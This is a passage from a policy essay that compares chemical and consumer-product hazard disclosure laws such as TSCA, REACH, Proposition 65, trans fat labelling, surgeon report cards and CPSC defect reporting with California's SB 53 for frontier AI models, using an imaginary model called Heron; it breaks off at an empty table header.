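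A Massachusetts factory can list ambitious ideas in its plan and abandon them later without breaking the law, so its engineers have little reason to hold back. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes a developer's framework binding. The state can therefore enforce the commitments in it, but may lose some of the frank exploration that makes a private plan useful. A legislature could ask for both a binding public framework and a confidential analysis of further safeguards, including their costs and the reasons for rejecting them.

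### Why model hazards are harder to compare

Factories report their releases in pounds, so anyone can add up the figures and compare them. A reporter can rank every plant in a county, and an investor can compare two chemical companies or check whether one has kept a promise. The studies of share prices and planning laws depended on having comparable figures. Because more than 20,000 facilities file each year, researchers can also look for fairly small effects.

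The weight of a release is a crude measure of its danger. EPA warns that a small release of one chemical may be more harmful than a large release of another, and that the risk also depends on whether anyone is exposed. Measured in pounds, a factory that replaced 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 500 pounds of a potent carcinogen would appear to have improved by 95%. EPA has a screening tool that partly corrects for this by accounting for toxicity and likely exposure. This is possible because toxicologists have studied many of these chemicals, and because a chemical such as toluene is the same substance wherever it is released.

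Nothing similar exists for AI models. Suppose the report on Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, shows that it completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks and answered 70% of a set of virology questions. A rival's model scores 55% and 60%. There is no accepted way to weigh hacking against virology, so the scores don't show which model is more dangerous. Even scores on the same subject may not be comparable, since each company chooses its own tests and how thorough to make them. Training compute does have a common unit, but as the o1-mini example showed, it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

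The trend would also be hard to interpret. A solvent maker can halve its emissions and still sell the same solvent, so a falling number is good news. But Heron's successor will probably be better at programming, and therefore at hacking, so its hacking score could rise even if the developer had become more careful. A useful report would have to include the scores with safeguards off and on, and who can use each version.

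California could get more comparable figures by requiring every large developer to run the same few tests under the same conditions. Journalists and investors could then compare models much as they compare factories, at least for the hazards the tests cover. But developers would learn to do well on those tests and might neglect other dangers, just as a factory can improve its figures by switching to a chemical it doesn't have to report.

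## Reporting known hazards against a duty to test: TSCA and REACH

The Toxics Release Inventory covers only chemicals that the government already considers toxic. Somebody has to study a chemical before it can go on such a list, and American and European law differ on who that should be. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, mostly requires chemical companies to report what they already know about the hazards of their chemicals. The European Union's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to investigate those hazards themselves.

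### Ninety days' notice, but no required tests

When the solvent maker invents a new solvent, TSCA requires it to notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production. The notice must cover the chemical's identity, how it will be made, the expected production volume, its intended uses and who might be exposed to it. The company must also send any test data it has, but it will have no results to send if the solvent has never been tested. It must describe any other health or environmental data it knows about or could reasonably find.

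Most companies were in that position. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's audit agency, cites EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. Such tests can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies without data weren't necessarily avoiding it on purpose.

EPA filled the gap with models that compare a new molecule with similar ones already tested. Their accuracy varied by effect. A 2001 industry study of polymers found them highly accurate at predicting toxicity to rainbow trout, but wrong about algae growth in about a quarter of cases. EPA told GAO that the models were more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a danger, though it had not validated them for regulatory use. Only about 20% of notices went on to a full review after this first screening.

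The exposure estimates are just as uncertain, because the company makes them before it has sold anything. If it tells EPA that the solvent is for sealed industrial machines and later sells it as a paint stripper, it doesn't have to correct the notice unless EPA has issued a specific rule about new uses. A developer that described a model to the state before training would have the same problem, since it might not yet know who would use the model or for what.

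A reasonable argument against requiring a full set of tests at this stage is that many of the studies would be wasted, since EPA says only about half of the chemicals in these notices ever reach the market. EPA could also ask for more testing when it had concerns. By about 2000, manufacturers had suspended EPA's review and done further testing in roughly 250 cases where restrictions on the chemical couldn't resolve the agency's concerns. But those companies ran the tests because EPA could block the chemical, a power that a pure disclosure law wouldn't give a regulator.

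EPA had much less influence over the 62,000 or so chemicals that were already on sale when its reviews began in 1979. To require tests on one of them, it had to issue a formal rule and find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure. EPA therefore often needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. By 2005 it had required them for fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

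Even test results that showed harm didn't always lead to action. GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program* (1991) reports that EPA evaluated industry tests on 13 chemicals and concluded that three were harmful, but had not regulated any of the three in response. One of them, used mainly to make nylon, affected an estimated 839,000 workers.

Before Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016, a company could usually start producing a new chemical once the review period ended, unless EPA stepped in. EPA must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, and if it has too little information, it must restrict the chemical or require testing. It can also now order tests without first finding that a chemical might be dangerous. But the amendments didn't require every notice to include a minimum set of tests. Environmental Defense Fund (2021), an advocacy group, complained that EPA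 still relied too heavily on models and wasn't imposing the restrictions or tests that the new law called for.

### An amnesty for unreported studies

TSCA also covers what companies learn after sending the notice. Under section 8(e), a company that obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk must tell EPA immediately. EPA first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days, then changed the deadline to 30 calendar days in 2003. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2011) explains that Congress added the duty partly because the asbestos industry had kept evidence of harm secret. The deadline runs from when any employee who can understand the information's significance obtains it, so a company can't delay reporting by keeping a result from its directors.

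Unlike California's duty to report critical safety incidents, this duty applies even when nobody has been hurt and nothing has gone wrong. A preliminary rat study that finds tumours is enough to trigger it. If a similar rule applied to AI, the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would have to report promptly if an evaluation showed that Heron could give expert-level help with a pathogen. SB 53 lets the developer wait until Heron's release and then summarise the result in its transparency report.

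By 1991 EPA had concluded from recent enforcement cases that some companies were not reporting what they should. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes how companies found serious effects in a study but discounted them because they judged that the evidence as a whole didn't point to a real risk. EPA held that companies should report certain serious effects, such as cancer or birth defects in animals, without that further assessment, and leave the judgement about risk to the agency. This applied even if the chemical was still in the laboratory and the company believed that nobody was exposed to it.

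Companies complained that the penalties for late reporting discouraged them from searching their old files. The complaint was self-serving, but it made sense. The maximum penalty at the time was $25,000 a day, so a company that found a year-old study in its files could in theory owe more than $9 million, while a company that never searched was much less likely to be caught.

EPA responded with a one-time amnesty. A company that audited its files and handed over its unreported studies would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would not pursue it for reporting those studies late. EPA warned companies that stayed out to expect active enforcement.

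About 125 companies signed up and submitted thousands of studies, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Campaigners later put the number of studies above 10,000. By either count, companies still had a great deal of unreported information in their files after fifteen years of a legal duty to report it, with heavy penalties on paper.

The terms of the amnesty encouraged companies to hand over doubtful cases as well, because a company reached the $1 million cap after 167 animal studies and paid nothing for any more. The submissions therefore don't prove that companies had concealed thousands of serious dangers. A reasonable toxicologist could probably have thought some of the studies unimportant, but EPA could only judge that once it had seen them.

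The amnesty didn't bring in every report either. In 1998, EPA accused Hewlett-Packard of violating several parts of TSCA, and the settlement required an audit of the company's other sites. Hewlett-Packard then submitted nine reports of substantial risk. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* notes that each could have led to a million-dollar case if the settlement hadn't capped the company's liability at $600,000 for the whole audit. Again, an audit with predictable penalties produced reports that the ordinary duty to report had not.

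### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951 DuPont used the chemical PFOA for its Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA stays in human blood for years. EPA (2013), a memorandum on the eventual settlement, sets out the evidence against the company. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA could cross the placenta. EPA dates the company's knowledge to 15 June 1981, so the report was due in early July under the 15-day deadline then in force.

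EPA learned of the study almost twenty years later, on 6 March 2001, from Robert Bilott rather than from DuPont. Bilott, a lawyer involved in a class action against the company over contaminated drinking water, had found the documents during the case and sent copies to the agency.

DuPont also knew by 1987 that drinking water in homes near the plant exceeded the company's own safety guideline of one part per billion for PFOA, and further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed it. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the terms of the company's waste permit. DuPont replied but left out the 1981 study.

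During the enforcement case, Bilott sent EPA blood tests from twelve people who lived near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, while EPA estimated the national average at about 5. DuPont then sent the agency 41 boxes of documents, which included three unreported 1997 studies of rats that had inhaled related chemicals. EPA eventually brought eight counts, seven under section 8(e).

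EPA and DuPont settled in December 2005. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) described the penalty as the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any environmental law. DuPont did not admit liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

EPA calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for the 1981 study alone. The actual penalty for all eight counts was less than 6% of that, or about $1,400 a day over the twenty years the study went unreported.

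EPA gives several reasons for settling for so much less. DuPont could argue that it had already reported similar findings in laboratory animals and that the human data merely confirmed them. If a judge had agreed that the delay didn't directly disrupt EPA's work, the maximum for the 1981 study would have fallen to $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties might have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e).

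The amnesty made the case harder for EPA to win. DuPont had joined the programme, and EPA had postponed the section covering environmental contamination while it worked out clearer guidance. DuPont could therefore argue that EPA had waived its right to punish the company over the drinking water. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the amnesty documents. A legislature that wants to protect candid reporting should state exactly which failures it forgives, or companies may claim protection for information they never handed over.

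The PFOA case also shows why disclosure is worth having. In January 2006, a month after the settlement, EPA invited DuPont and seven other companies to stop using PFOA and related chemicals by 2015, and they agreed. It is impossible to say how much EPA, the lawsuits and bad publicity each contributed, but regulators, plaintiffs and the press did not have much to act on while the evidence was in DuPont's files. DuPont had the figures for years without fixing the water supply, so the change came from other people finding out, not from the company learning more about its own product.

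### Reports that nobody could use

A hazard report helps only if the agency reads it. EPA has received more than 20,000 reports of substantial risk since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The agency used to post many of them on a searchable public website, including 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018. From the start of 2019 to late 2021 it posted only one, although companies had submitted reports on more than 1,200 chemicals, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

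EPA's own scientists also had trouble using the companies' reports. The Intercept (2021) reported that the agency was putting them into an internal database that was hard to open and search, so little or none of the information reached the staff assessing the chemicals. One employee thought there was a very good chance that some assessments had reached the wrong conclusion as a result. The account comes from whistleblowers, but a later EPA announcement supports at least part of it. EPA (2025) said it had cleared an extensive backlog by reviewing over 3,000 of the companies' notifications, and had sent more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency.

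EPA's record is a reason to doubt that confidential reports to Cal OES will achieve much. EPA had toxicologists, decades of practice and the power to restrict a chemical if it found a problem, but it still let thousands of reports pile up. California will receive far fewer summaries, so reading them will be easier, but the public can't check whether anyone has.

### REACH and the rising price of selling more

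Europe once had much the same problem with old chemicals as the United States. Companies had to test new substances before selling them, but the about 100,000 substances already on the market in 1981 were largely exempt. REACH ended that distinction by requiring any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The required data increase with the quantity.

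The table shows the main requirements. Each row adds to the rows above it, and the deadlines applied to substances already on the market.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main information added | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Basic physical properties and, for new or suspect substances, simple tests such as skin irritation and toxicity to water fleas | 31 May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction and a written safety assessment | 31 May 2018 |
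| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study and a study of effects on the developing foetus | 31 May 2013 |
| 1,000 or more | Further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer | 30 November 2010 |

A company may leave out a test that it finds technically impossible or can show is unnecessary, as long as it explains why. Companies that sell the same substance normally register it jointly to share the costs and avoid repeating animal studies.

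REACH combines disclosure with restrictions on the sale and use of chemicals. Under its central article, headed "No data, no market", a company must register a substance before it can legally sell it in the quantities covered. European authorities can also ban particular uses of a substance or allow companies to use it only with permission. Any change in companies' behaviour since 2007 could therefore be a response to the data, to the restrictions or to both.

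Registration is still far from approval. If the 90-day study shows that the solvent damages the liver, the company can register it with that result and sell it to anyone who still wants it. The company has to pass the information on to its customers and describe how to handle the solvent safely. REACH does stop companies from selling an untested product at the price of an average one, which is what made ignorance profitable in the theoretical models.

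The stages also address the best argument for TSCA's undemanding notice. A company making two tonnes of an experimental coating doesn't have to pay for the studies appropriate for a chemical in wide household use, so it loses little money on testing if the coating fails. Once the coating succeeds, the company owes more data and can pay for them out of its sales.

### Thin files and missing substances

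By the last REACH registration deadline in May 2018, more than 13,000 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances. No comparable collection of safety data on so many substances existed before REACH, and TSCA never produced one for chemicals already on the market. ECHA publishes much of the REACH data online.

The files were often incomplete. In 2015 German government scientists reported on a screening of registrations for substances made in quantities of at least 1,000 tonnes, which face the strictest requirements. More than half of the files clearly failed at least one requirement. ECHA has also found important information missing from most of the files it has examined in detail. ECHA's finding probably overstates the problem because the agency concentrates on files that look weak, but the German scientists looked at the whole group.

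One reason is that ECHA first checks only whether a file is complete, and a completed section may contain a poor argument. Instead of testing a substance, companies often argue that it will behave like a similar one. EPA uses the same method for new chemicals, but in Europe the company has to make the argument. A company whose argument is wrong can usually keep selling the substance while ECHA reviews the file and asks for more information, which can take years.

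REACH deliberately makes an exception to its "no data, no market" rule for the more demanding animal studies. A company must send ECHA a proposal before conducting one, so that the agency can prevent unnecessary tests. The company can register and sell the substance without the study's results while ECHA considers the proposal and the study is under way.

An AI law that required developers to submit a file before selling a model would probably meet the same difficulties. If regulators had checked only that Heron's report contained a section on biological weapons, the developer could have filled it with results from a week of testing on easy questions. The European experience suggests that regulators should budget from the first year for staff to examine the substance of the files. European law at first required checks on a minimum of only 5% of registrations in each tonnage band, and the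 Commission later raised that minimum to 20%.

### Staying under a threshold

Any law that demands more above a threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. Suppose the solvent maker sells 95 tonnes a year in Europe at a profit of €1,000 a tonne, and that the studies required at 100 tonnes would cost it €300,000. Increasing sales to 110 tonnes would add €15,000 a year in profit, so the company would need 20 years to recover the cost of the studies and would do better to stop at 99 tonnes. If it could sell 500 tonnes, it would earn an extra €405,000 a year and recover the cost within the first year.

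REACH gives companies an obvious incentive to keep their tonnage just below each threshold. Economists call this bunching because it should leave an unusual number of companies there, but it is hard to say how many act on the incentive. The public register gives tonnages in broad bands, so an outsider can't distinguish a company that sells 99 tonnes from one that sells 20. The thresholds also apply to each company separately, so five importers that bring in 900 kilograms each can put 4.5 tonnes of a substance on the market without any of them having to register it.

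The number of registrations is weak evidence that REACH led companies to withdraw substances or make less of them. When the European Commission proposed REACH, it expected companies to register about 30,000 substances, but they registered roughly 8,000 fewer. Companies may have withdrawn some substances because the data would have cost more than the sales were worth, and some may have cut production below the one-tonne threshold for registration. The original estimate may also have been too high.

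Withdrawals would not necessarily make anyone safer, either. The basic tests cost about the same for a harmless dye with three customers as for a toxic one, so the expense can drive out both. If companies replaced a substance because its registration file revealed a danger, that is a gain. But Europe has also restricted the most dangerous substances or put them on the permission list, so a manufacturer may have given one up because of those rules without ever looking at the file.

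### What tonnage measures and compute does not

Like REACH's tonnage bands, California's threshold of 10^26 operations is based on a number that a company can calculate itself and plan around, but the two numbers measure different things. Tonnage is a rough guide to exposure. If the solvent maker sells 1,000 tonnes instead of 10, many more workers will probably breathe the vapour, and more solvent will end up in rivers. Tonnage is almost no guide to whether the solvent is toxic, which is why the company has to test it.

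Unlike tonnage, training compute roughly indicates what a model may be able to do, and so its hazard, but not how many people will use it. Heron's training compute was the same when twenty engineers had access to the model as after ten million customers had signed up. A closer equivalent of tonnage would be the number of users, or the computing power used to run the model after release.

A company's tonnage rises as its product sells more, so REACH can require more information as use grows. A developer uses most of its training compute before it has sold anything, and the figure normally stays the same however popular the model becomes. A compute threshold therefore works well as an early trigger, but it can't by itself add requirements in later stages the way REACH does.

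Tonnage also remains a consistent measure over time. A tonne of toluene bought in 2026 is as toxic as a tonne bought in 2007, and invoices and customs records can confirm the quantity. As training methods improve, however, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer computing operations. A developer might therefore be able to avoid SB 53 just by waiting, whereas a solvent maker has to turn customers away to stay below 100 tonnes.

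Tonnage is a poor measure of risk for substances that are dangerous in small amounts, or that build up in the body as PFOA does. REACH partly allows for this by having required companies that made as little as one tonne a year to register substances already known to cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm by the first deadline in 2010. SB 53 has no such exception, so a model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations stays outside the law no matter how well it answers virologists' questions.

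## Product hazards: warnings, labels, report cards and defect reports

TSCA and REACH mostly deal with chemicals long before they reach customers. Governments also make companies disclose the hazards of products and services people buy, from crisps and toys to heart operations. The buyer is often the person at risk, so disclosure should be more likely to work here than with factory fumes or bioweapons. Companies improved some products a great deal, but in other cases improving the published figures was easier than improving the product or service.

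### Proposition 65 and the label nobody wants

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It bars businesses from "knowingly and intentionally" exposing anyone to a chemical that the state knows to cause cancer or reproductive harm without a "clear and reasonable warning" (Public.Law, *Health and Safety Code section 25249.6*). The state lists about 900 chemicals, and businesses have 12 months to comply after it adds one, according to *AB 2577* (2026), the California State Assembly's analysis of a bill to reform the law.

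The solvent maker can keep selling a paint stripper that contains a listed carcinogen indefinitely if the can carries a warning. It can also avoid the warning by making customers' exposure low enough. For carcinogens, the limit is the level that would cause no more than one extra cancer among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. A company that gets sued has to prove that exposure to its product doesn't exceed that level, so it can't defend itself by saying it never measured the exposure.

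Many companies would apparently rather change a product than put a Proposition 65 warning on it. Jennifer Ohayon and her colleagues interviewed 32 people at large manufacturers and retailers, and 78% said the law had led businesses to reformulate products, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025). Among the manufacturers, 63% said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California. Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows* reports that 41% of interviewees eliminated listed chemicals instead of reducing them to a permitted level, partly because the law doesn't make clear what concentrations in a product those levels correspond to, which left companies open to lawsuits.

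The list also helped companies learn what was in their own goods. A retailer may not know what its supplier puts in a plastic handle, and 69% of interviewees used Proposition 65 to ask suppliers about ingredients. Several had dropped suppliers that wouldn't change their formulas.

All this comes from a few companies' descriptions of themselves, and managers have an obvious reason to say that their firms remove carcinogens. But some of the changes are well known. In *Proposition 65* (2025), OEHHA, the state office that runs the programme, credits a legal settlement with reducing acrylamide in crisps and chips from Heinz and other companies. Acrylamide is a chemical that forms when starchy food gets very hot. In 2011, California listed a chemical found in some caramel colouring, and several big soft drink companies then changed their recipes.

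### Did Californians' exposure fall?

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for an effect in blood and urine samples that a federal health survey collected between 1999 and 2016. For 11 chemicals, they could compare levels before and after California added the chemical to its list or listed it for another kind of harm. Levels of bisphenol A (BPA), used in some plastics and can linings, fell significantly after the state listed it in 2013. So did levels of three phthalates, which are common in plastics. But levels of some chemicals that California had never listed also fell, including parabens, preservatives that consumer campaigns had made unpopular.

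Knox and colleagues tested whether levels of 11 listed chemicals fell faster in Californians than in other Americans, and found no significant difference for any of them. The law may have had no effect, or companies may have changed their recipes for the whole country, as most of the manufacturers in the interviews said they did. If they did, people in other states would have benefited as much as Californians, and the comparison would show no difference however well the law worked.

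The researchers favour the second explanation for several chemicals, including BPA. They have some stake in the answer, since Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* discloses that payments from Proposition 65 enforcement cases helped fund the work. Still, they reported no difference between Californians and everyone else, and the interviews give an independent reason to expect it.

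The study also found signs that companies replaced listed chemicals with similar ones. Median BPA levels fell by 15% between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys, while levels of bisphenol S (BPS), a similar chemical that can serve the same purpose, rose by 20%. These percentages don't show whether people's total exposure to the two chemicals rose or fell. California later listed BPS as harmful too, and companies could face penalties over it from the end of 2024, more than a decade after the state first listed BPA. Nearly a fifth of the violation notices in 2025 involved BPS, mostly in receipt paper and thermal labels, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

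### Private lawsuits and too many warnings

Prosecutors can enforce Proposition 65, but private citizens and groups do most of the enforcing. Anyone can sue in the public interest after giving the company and prosecutors 60 days' notice, unless a prosecutor has already taken up the case. A successful plaintiff can keep a quarter of the civil penalty and recover legal fees. Private enforcers sent over 5,000 notices in 2025, according to *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (Wagner, Lizano and Fortelka, 2026).

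Private enforcement of California's Proposition 65 gives companies far more reason to worry than a small government office could, but much of the settlement money goes to lawyers. The California Attorney General counted 898 settlements in 2019, worth $29.8 million in total, and attorneys' fees and costs took 76% of that. CalChamber, a business lobby, complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) of a "bounty hunter" environment in which companies must decide whether to fight expensive claims.

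CalChamber's members would benefit from fewer lawsuits, but the attorney general has also criticised some of the settlements. In 2024 he objected to one with Bumble Bee Foods because it allowed exposure to mercury to increase without a warning. The court approved it anyway. In an earlier case over benzene from propane tanks, the attorney general objected that the agreed warnings would never reach the customer. AB 2577 proposed requiring settlements over missing warnings to either provide the warning or reduce the exposure. The law didn't already require this, so a large number of enforcement actions doesn't prove that anyone is safer.

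The best-known complaint about Proposition 65 is that Californians see so many warnings that they ignore them. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) describes warnings on store shelves and in public garages all over the state. A business pays no penalty for an unnecessary warning but can be sued for a missing one, so it often posts one when unsure. Until new rules took full effect in 2018, most warnings didn't have to name the chemical.

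Over-warning is a poor guide to how much the law has achieved, because shoppers never see a warning on a product that has been reformulated to avoid one. A shampoo maker has good reason to change its formula if its bottle carries a cancer warning and rival bottles on the same shelf don't. The owner of a car park, by contrast, can't remove the benzene from exhaust fumes, and drivers who need a space will ignore the sign.

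Courts have started to use the First Amendment to limit California's warnings. According to National Law Review, a federal court permanently barred the warnings for acrylamide in food because they forced businesses to convey disputed scientific information. California appealed. The same court ruled against cancer warnings for titanium dioxide in cosmetics, and in June 2026 the attorney general conceded that the warnings for diethanolamine, an ingredient in some personal care products, were also unconstitutional. A requirement to print the amount of acrylamide in a packet would probably be easier to defend, as would a requirement to publish an AI model's test results, because both disclose measurements without interpreting them.

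### Washington's reports on children's products

Washington State's Children's Safe Products Act (2008) requires manufacturers to tell the state if products they make for children contain chemicals on an official list. *A Toxicological Framework for the Prioritization of Children's Safe Product Act Data* explains that children need special attention because they put things in their mouths, spend more time on the floor and receive a larger dose for their size than adults do.

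A manufacturer reports the chemical, its purpose, the type of product and a concentration range. The state publishes these reports in a database, but they cover categories such as dolls or babies' bibs, not individual models. A parent can't tell from a company's report which of its dolls contains the chemical, and the packaging has no warning.

The trend in the number of reports is weak evidence of whether toys became safer. Washington phased in the duty from 2012, starting with the largest companies, so the total was bound to rise as smaller ones joined. In 2017 the state expanded the list from 66 chemicals to 85, which would increase the count again even if every toy stayed the same. A fall could mean that companies had removed a chemical, discontinued a line of products or failed to file. One report can cover a few hundred toys or a million, so even an accurate count wouldn't measure children's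 exposure.

The act also limits lead, cadmium and phthalates, and in 2016 the legislature banned five flame retardants from children's products. Any fall in these chemicals could be due to the restrictions rather than the reporting. The reports may have helped bring about the ban, because campaigners could cite companies' own statements that they used flame retardants. The main use of such a database is probably to help officials choose what to investigate. *A Toxicological Framework* uses the data in this way to prioritize chemicals.

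### Trans fat and a number everyone could read

From 1 January 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required labels on packaged food to show the grams of trans fat in each serving. Most trans fat came from partially hydrogenated oil, a cheap solid fat that gave biscuits and pastries a good texture and a long shelf life. Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease, but the rule didn't limit how much a company could use.

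The FDA estimated that Americans' average intake of trans fat fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012, a drop of 78%. Blood tests by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention support the estimate, showing that trans fat levels in white adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. The FDA acted against the ingredient itself only in June 2015, when it decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe and gave companies three years to stop using them.

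Most of the decline therefore happened before the federal restriction, but the label wasn't the only pressure on companies. Denmark limited trans fat in 2003, New York City voted in 2006 to restrict it in restaurants, and California passed a similar law in 2008. Campaigners sued Kraft over Oreos, and McDonald's paid $8.5 million to settle claims that it hadn't told customers about delays in changing its cooking oil. The blood tests can't distinguish trans fat eaten in packaged food from trans fat eaten in restaurant food, which didn't carry the label.

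Some companies changed their recipes before the trans fat label became mandatory in 2006, but they could still have been responding to it. The FDA had published the rule in July 2003, and a food company would want its new recipe ready before it had to print the number. No study can neatly separate the label's effect from other causes, but the label probably accounts for a good part of the fall in trans fat. A shopper could compare two packets of biscuits in seconds, and a company that got its figure down to zero could advertise that.

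Some of the oils that could replace trans fat were high in saturated fat, so food companies risked swapping one cause of heart disease for another. Mozaffarian, Jacobson and Greenstein (2010) examined 83 reformulated products and found that most contained less trans fat and saturated fat combined than before. The trans-fat label led to better substitution than Proposition 65 did with BPA, perhaps partly because saturated fat was already on the same label, which made a bad replacement harder to hide.

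The label still had a loophole that let companies round amounts of trans fat below half a gram per serving down to zero. Someone who ate five servings with 0.4 grams each would get 2 grams from food whose label showed none.

Other food labels have had less consistent effects. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, includes two studies that found no effect on recipes from labels that gave figures without interpreting them. Nearly all the studies of labels that interpreted the figures, such as red, amber and green traffic lights, found some effect. Trans fat figures may have needed less interpretation because zero was plainly the best amount.

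### Surgeons who chose their patients

New York's Department of Health began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in 1990. The newspaper *Newsday* then sued for individual surgeons' rates and published them in 1991. The state adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, because otherwise surgeons who took the hardest cases would have looked the worst.

This adjustment must be very accurate to prevent gaming. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death and 10 very sick ones with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of them will die. If the state's formula puts the sick patients' risk at only 10%, it will predict 2.8 deaths, and she will seem 36% worse than average. She can bring her score back to average by refusing the ten sick patients.

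New York's risk-adjusted death rate fell 41% between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17% to 2.45%, but the unadjusted rate fell only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. The gap arose because hospitals reported that their patients had become sicker. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease more than doubled in two years. Hospitals may have been exaggerating, or they may have started recording illnesses they used to overlook, and either would lower the risk-adjusted rate even if care had not improved.

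Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether the report cards changed which patients had surgery. Using 1987 to 1994 records of elderly patients in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, they compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, with other states. They followed everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as those who had a bypass. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so that group is much harder to manipulate than the group they choose to operate on.

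After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. Surgeons also operated on more heart attack patients overall, and hospitals spent more. Heart failure and repeat heart attacks became more common among sicker heart attack patients. The report cards helped match difficult cases with the hospitals best able to treat them, but the paper concludes that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

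Surveys support part of this account. Schneider and Epstein (1996) found that 63% of Pennsylvania heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients in response to the state's report card. Two years later they reported that only 12% of the state's bypass patients had known about the report card before surgery.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion about New York, finding that elderly patients weren't losing access to bypass surgery or leaving the state for it in greater numbers. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% there between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. But the study looked at people who had the operation, so the better result could partly reflect healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues reduce this problem by studying a wider group, though evidence from two states over a few years isn't enough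 to settle the question for report cards in general.

Some hospitals improved. St Peter's Hospital in Albany found from its figures that its excess deaths were mostly among emergency patients, and it began to stabilise these patients before operating. About a quarter of its emergency bypass patients died in 1992, and none died in 1993. The group was small, so luck probably contributed to the drop.

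An AI developer could improve its score in a similar way, by reporting results for a version with extra filters and selling some customers a version without them.

### Defects reported in confidence

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report dangerous products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods. A company must report if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty can apply before anyone gets hurt, and a report is not an admission of fault.

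The law requires companies to report "immediately", which the agency interprets as within 24 hours. If a kettle maker hears that two handles have snapped and isn't sure whether the design caused it, the company can investigate first, but normally for no more than ten working days. Since 2022, the maximum civil penalty has been $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations.

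Companies still report late. In 2018, the exercise company Peloton began receiving reports of people and objects getting pulled under its Tread+ treadmill. By the time it told the CPSC in March 2021, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. In 2023 it agreed to pay $19 million for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills. In a worse case, two executives who sold Gree dehumidifiers knew by September 2012 that the machines could catch fire, but waited about six months to tell the agency while sales continued. A jury convicted them in 2023 in the first criminal trial for failing to report under the act.

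These cases show that penalties didn't prevent every delay, but don't show how common delays are, because the agency can punish only the delays it discovers. The CPSC also rewards quick action. Under its Fast Track programme, a company that reports a problem and is ready to start a recall within 20 working days avoids a formal preliminary finding that its product is hazardous.

The public usually learns about the report only when the company announces a recall. The act generally stops the CPSC from publishing a company's report unless the company agrees to publication or to a plan for fixing the problem, the agency files a complaint, or the agency finds that public safety requires disclosure. Before releasing most other safety information that names a manufacturer, the agency must give the company time to comment, usually 15 days. Confidentiality makes sense for an early report that may turn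 out to be a false alarm, but it can leave people using a dangerous product while the agency and the company negotiate.

On 5 April 2019, Fisher-Price and the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned that ten babies had died since 2015 in the Rock 'n Play, the company's sloping baby sleeper. Three days later, *Consumer Reports* linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using data that the agency had released by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the recall, though the company might eventually have recalled them without the article.

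Section 15(b) has changed products mainly through recalls, which work better for goods still in shops than for goods in people's homes. CPSC figures from 2017 suggest that only about 6% of recalled items that consumers already have are returned or repaired. Early reporting is therefore very important, because it lets the company stop selling the product before more people take it home.

### When disclosure changed the product

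| Rule | Who receives the information | Change in the product | Change only in the report or label |
|---|---|---|---|
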